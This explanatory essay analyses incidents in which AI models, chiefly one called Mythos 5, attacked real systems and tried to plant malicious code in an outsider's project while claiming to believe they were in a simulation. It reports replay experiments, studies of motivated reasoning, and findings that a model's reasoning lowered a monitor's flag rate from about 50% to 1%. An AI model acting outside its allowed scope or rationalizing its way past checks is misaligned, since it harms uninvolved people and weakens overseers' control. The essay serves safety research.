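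In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about belief, saying it should not have relied "solely on what Claude said it believed". It now judged the behavior misaligned because the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It still found no goal beyond the task and no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had already raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

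The new judgment used several kinds of evidence. For one, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies read 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so in only 1% of cases.

This comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies had not read that there was no internet access. A model that has read this might give the internet a 1% chance of being real. If it then sees a result four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, its odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, so it should still think it is probably in a simulation. But after four independent results like this, the odds are 256:99, or a 72% chance that the internet is real. Given the prompt, it could therefore be reasonable for Mythos 5 to explain away the first few signs,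 but not to keep doing so throughout a run of more than 1,800 actions, unless it had good reason to expect a simulation elaborate enough to fake them all.

Second, the researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although it had since seen more evidence that it was on the real internet.

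The third and most revealing kind of evidence comes from asking the model to justify its actions. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called this figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less. It had learned nothing new about the target, but it now had to defend its decision. In such confrontations, the model withdrew its earlier admission that the target might be real 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. The withdrawals changed what the model said, but its belief may have stayed the same.

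### A belief that suits the goal

Critics of the July account argued that Claude's wish to finish the task may have shaped its belief. A model that wants to complete an attack but has learned not to harm real people can satisfy both aims by concluding that no real people are involved. On this view, Anthropic could be wrong to excuse Claude even if it described Claude's belief correctly.

A small example shows the difference. Let p be the probability the model gives to the target being real, h the weight it puts on avoiding harm to a real target, and v the value it places on finishing the task. The model attacks when v is greater than p × h. Suppose v is 3.

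| Account | p that the evidence supports | p that the model acts on | h | p × h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Belief shaped by the goal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Recklessness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

All three models attack. Measuring p would identify the reckless one, just as measuring Ana's belief about rain would distinguish her from Ben. But it would not separate the first two, which have the same belief and care equally about harm, and differ only in how they arrived at that belief. If the second model had viewed the evidence accurately, its expected harm would have been 5 and it would not have attacked.

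Most methods for inferring beliefs and goals assume that desires don't affect beliefs. In the formula for the student at the food trucks, for example, his new belief depends on what he sees and what he believed before, but not on what he wants for lunch. If wanting Mexican food made him more confident that the Mexican truck was there, the method would wrongly count part of his desire as ordinary expectation.

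The remedy also depends on which account is right. Better information should correct an honest mistake, but a model whose goal shapes its beliefs may find reasons to dismiss it.

### Evidence from training

Researchers can study such reasoning under controlled conditions by training a model to pursue a goal and then asking it to act against that goal. Howe and Carroll (2025) did this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to train one version to recommend a small immediate payoff over a larger delayed one. They then gave it written principles that favored waiting.

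As training went on, the models followed the principles less and twisted them more to justify what they had learned to do. A larger model scored how genuine the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. Its score was within one point of a human rater's in 46 of 50 sampled cases.

The best control was to train two models in opposite directions. One learned to prefer safe options and the other risky ones, and each then received principles favoring the opposite preference. Both increasingly argued for the option that training had rewarded. The merits of the options were the same for both models, so they cannot explain this result.

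The experiment is limited evidence about Claude. The main prompts had the model state the correct answer before working through the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. A more direct prompt usually produced the same trend, but less smoothly. The models in the experiment also reasoned about how to apply instructions, whereas Mythos 5 drew conclusions about a question of fact.

Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll found a growing number of cases in which a small monitor rejected an answer when given only the answer, but approved it when also given the reasoning. Anthropic found the same weakness in one of its monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, but about 50% when the researchers removed the model's reasoning.

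A model may sometimes reach a conclusion before it writes the argument for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint and looked for cases where the model adopted the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes on its activations predicted these cases as well as a monitor that read all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor. But a hint can also be evidence, like the answer key in the lie detection tests, so some of these models may have honestly changed their minds without saying why.

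There is also evidence that training a model to cheat can stop it from representing its own cheating as deception.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for a cause and found no single one. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late, so training did not seem to reward them consistently. Anthropic also compared the released model with a version trained on more tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. Biased reasoning averaged 2.8 in that version and 4.1 in the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). This fits the critics' argument, since a model more willing to give up has less need for a convenient belief. But the extra training could also have taught it to reason more carefully.

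Claude's belief that it was in a simulation could also have come from training, without any wish to believe it. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training. It could then keep making this assumption on the real internet. This would explain a strong initial belief, but not why Mythos 5 lowered its estimate when the researchers challenged it.

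### Replaying the incidents with clearer evidence

If a model attacks only because it thinks its target is simulated, showing it that the target is real should stop it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcripts from chosen points with edited evidence.

When Mythos 5 saw signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same share as without those signs. The researchers then added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading this, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

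The first result could reflect either recklessness or an honest mistake, because a model can admit that a target may be real while thinking it probably isn't. If the signs raised p from 0.01 to 0.2, the honestly mistaken model in the table would admit the possibility and still attack, because 0.2 × 10 is less than 3. The second result rules out complete indifference to whether the target was real, but not a milder recklessness. A model with an h of 4 would still attack at a p of 0.5 and would stop only once p reached 0.75.

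The other two models responded differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** already knew that its target was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It attacked or explored the company's system in 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with a record showing a years-old business. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. Its mistake was about permission. But it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had.
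- **The internal research model** had stopped on its own, which the July report treated as an encouraging sign. When the researchers replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Replacing the real company's name with a fictional one reduced this to zero. Recognizing a real company therefore mattered, but the model usually failed to act on it.

A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Because the model had the same information in both cases, the difference suggests that its decision procedure was faulty and gave too much weight to continuing what it had already started.

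UK AISI ran similar replays after a separate incident in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a project maintained by someone unconnected to the test.

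Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary of earlier work that the model continued from. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three in 25.

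This is stronger evidence against an honest mistake than Anthropic's replays, because the model attacked even though it could draw the right conclusion from the summary. However, the answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so the model may not have drawn that conclusion while working. The clarifications also appeared at the start of runs of up to 50 turns, so the momentum seen in Anthropic's replays could have weakened their effect. That may be why a single clear line stopped Mythos 5 in one study but 16 clarifications did not in the other.

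Järviniemi and colleagues also asked several models whether the maintainer was real and counted 15 kinds of bad argument in their replies. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, even though human programmers commonly use such assistants. It made more bad arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and all the bad arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. But a strong prior belief in a simulation would also bias errors toward that conclusion, so the pattern alone does not show that the model's goal caused the errors.

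A more direct test would keep the evidence fixed and change what the model stands to gain. When the model no longer needs to attack, its confidence that the target is simulated should fall if its goal was shaping that belief, and stay the same if the model was honestly mistaken.

Anthropic came close to this test when it told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was down, which shows that it was not determined to attack. To show that the task had shaped its belief, researchers would also need to find that the option to quit made the model more willing to conclude that the internet was real.

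### Changing the belief inside the model

Researchers could also try to change the model's belief without changing the evidence. They would find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes simulated from real settings, and shift the activations toward "real" while the model works. If the model attacked because it honestly mistook the target for a simulation, it should stop, whereas a reckless model should continue. A model whose goal shapes its beliefs might stop at first, then find new reasons to think the target is simulated.

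Such a push could also make the model more cautious in general, so researchers would need to compare its effects with those of random pushes and check that it changes other choices that depend on the belief. They would also have to separate two beliefs that both count as "thinking it is a test". A model may attack because it thinks its targets are simulated and expects no harm, or it may hold back because it thinks its testers are checking its alignment and expects them to be watching.

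The second belief, that the model is in an alignment test, makes newer models' improvement hard to interpret. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. The newer models may care more about outsiders, or they may have recognized the test. Suppressing only their belief that they are in an alignment test could show which explanation is right.

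Anthropic ran a related experiment on the internal research model by editing its written reasoning rather than its activations. When the researchers inserted a statement that the company was real, the model backed off in every replay. It backed off in 14% of replays when they inserted a neutral statement, and in none when they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated. The effects are large, but the edit may have changed more than the belief. As in the grid world, a model may follow the conclusion it finds in its own reasoning.

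### Translating activations into text

Anthropic also looked for signs of beliefs the models did not write down. It used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which produce a paragraph describing a model's activations, and a simpler tool that compares activations with those that typically come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated when taking 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. The simpler tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

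Mythos 5 may have had doubts it did not express, but these results are only weak evidence of that. In one description, a "real" payment page had loaded, which may just mean that the page worked. It would help to know how often the tool produces such descriptions when a model is in a simulation and has no doubt that it is.

NLAs also described some of the model's answers as rationalizations. Anthropic found a stable signal of this in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarize the text. The signal also appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the internal research model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where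 that model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is useful, but those answers also contained no argument for continuing.

Anthropic warns that NLA readings can contain made-up content. It trusts the models' reasoning and answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting those. In a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that translating activations into text was proving feasible and that Anthropic was already basing some of its monitors on such tools. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
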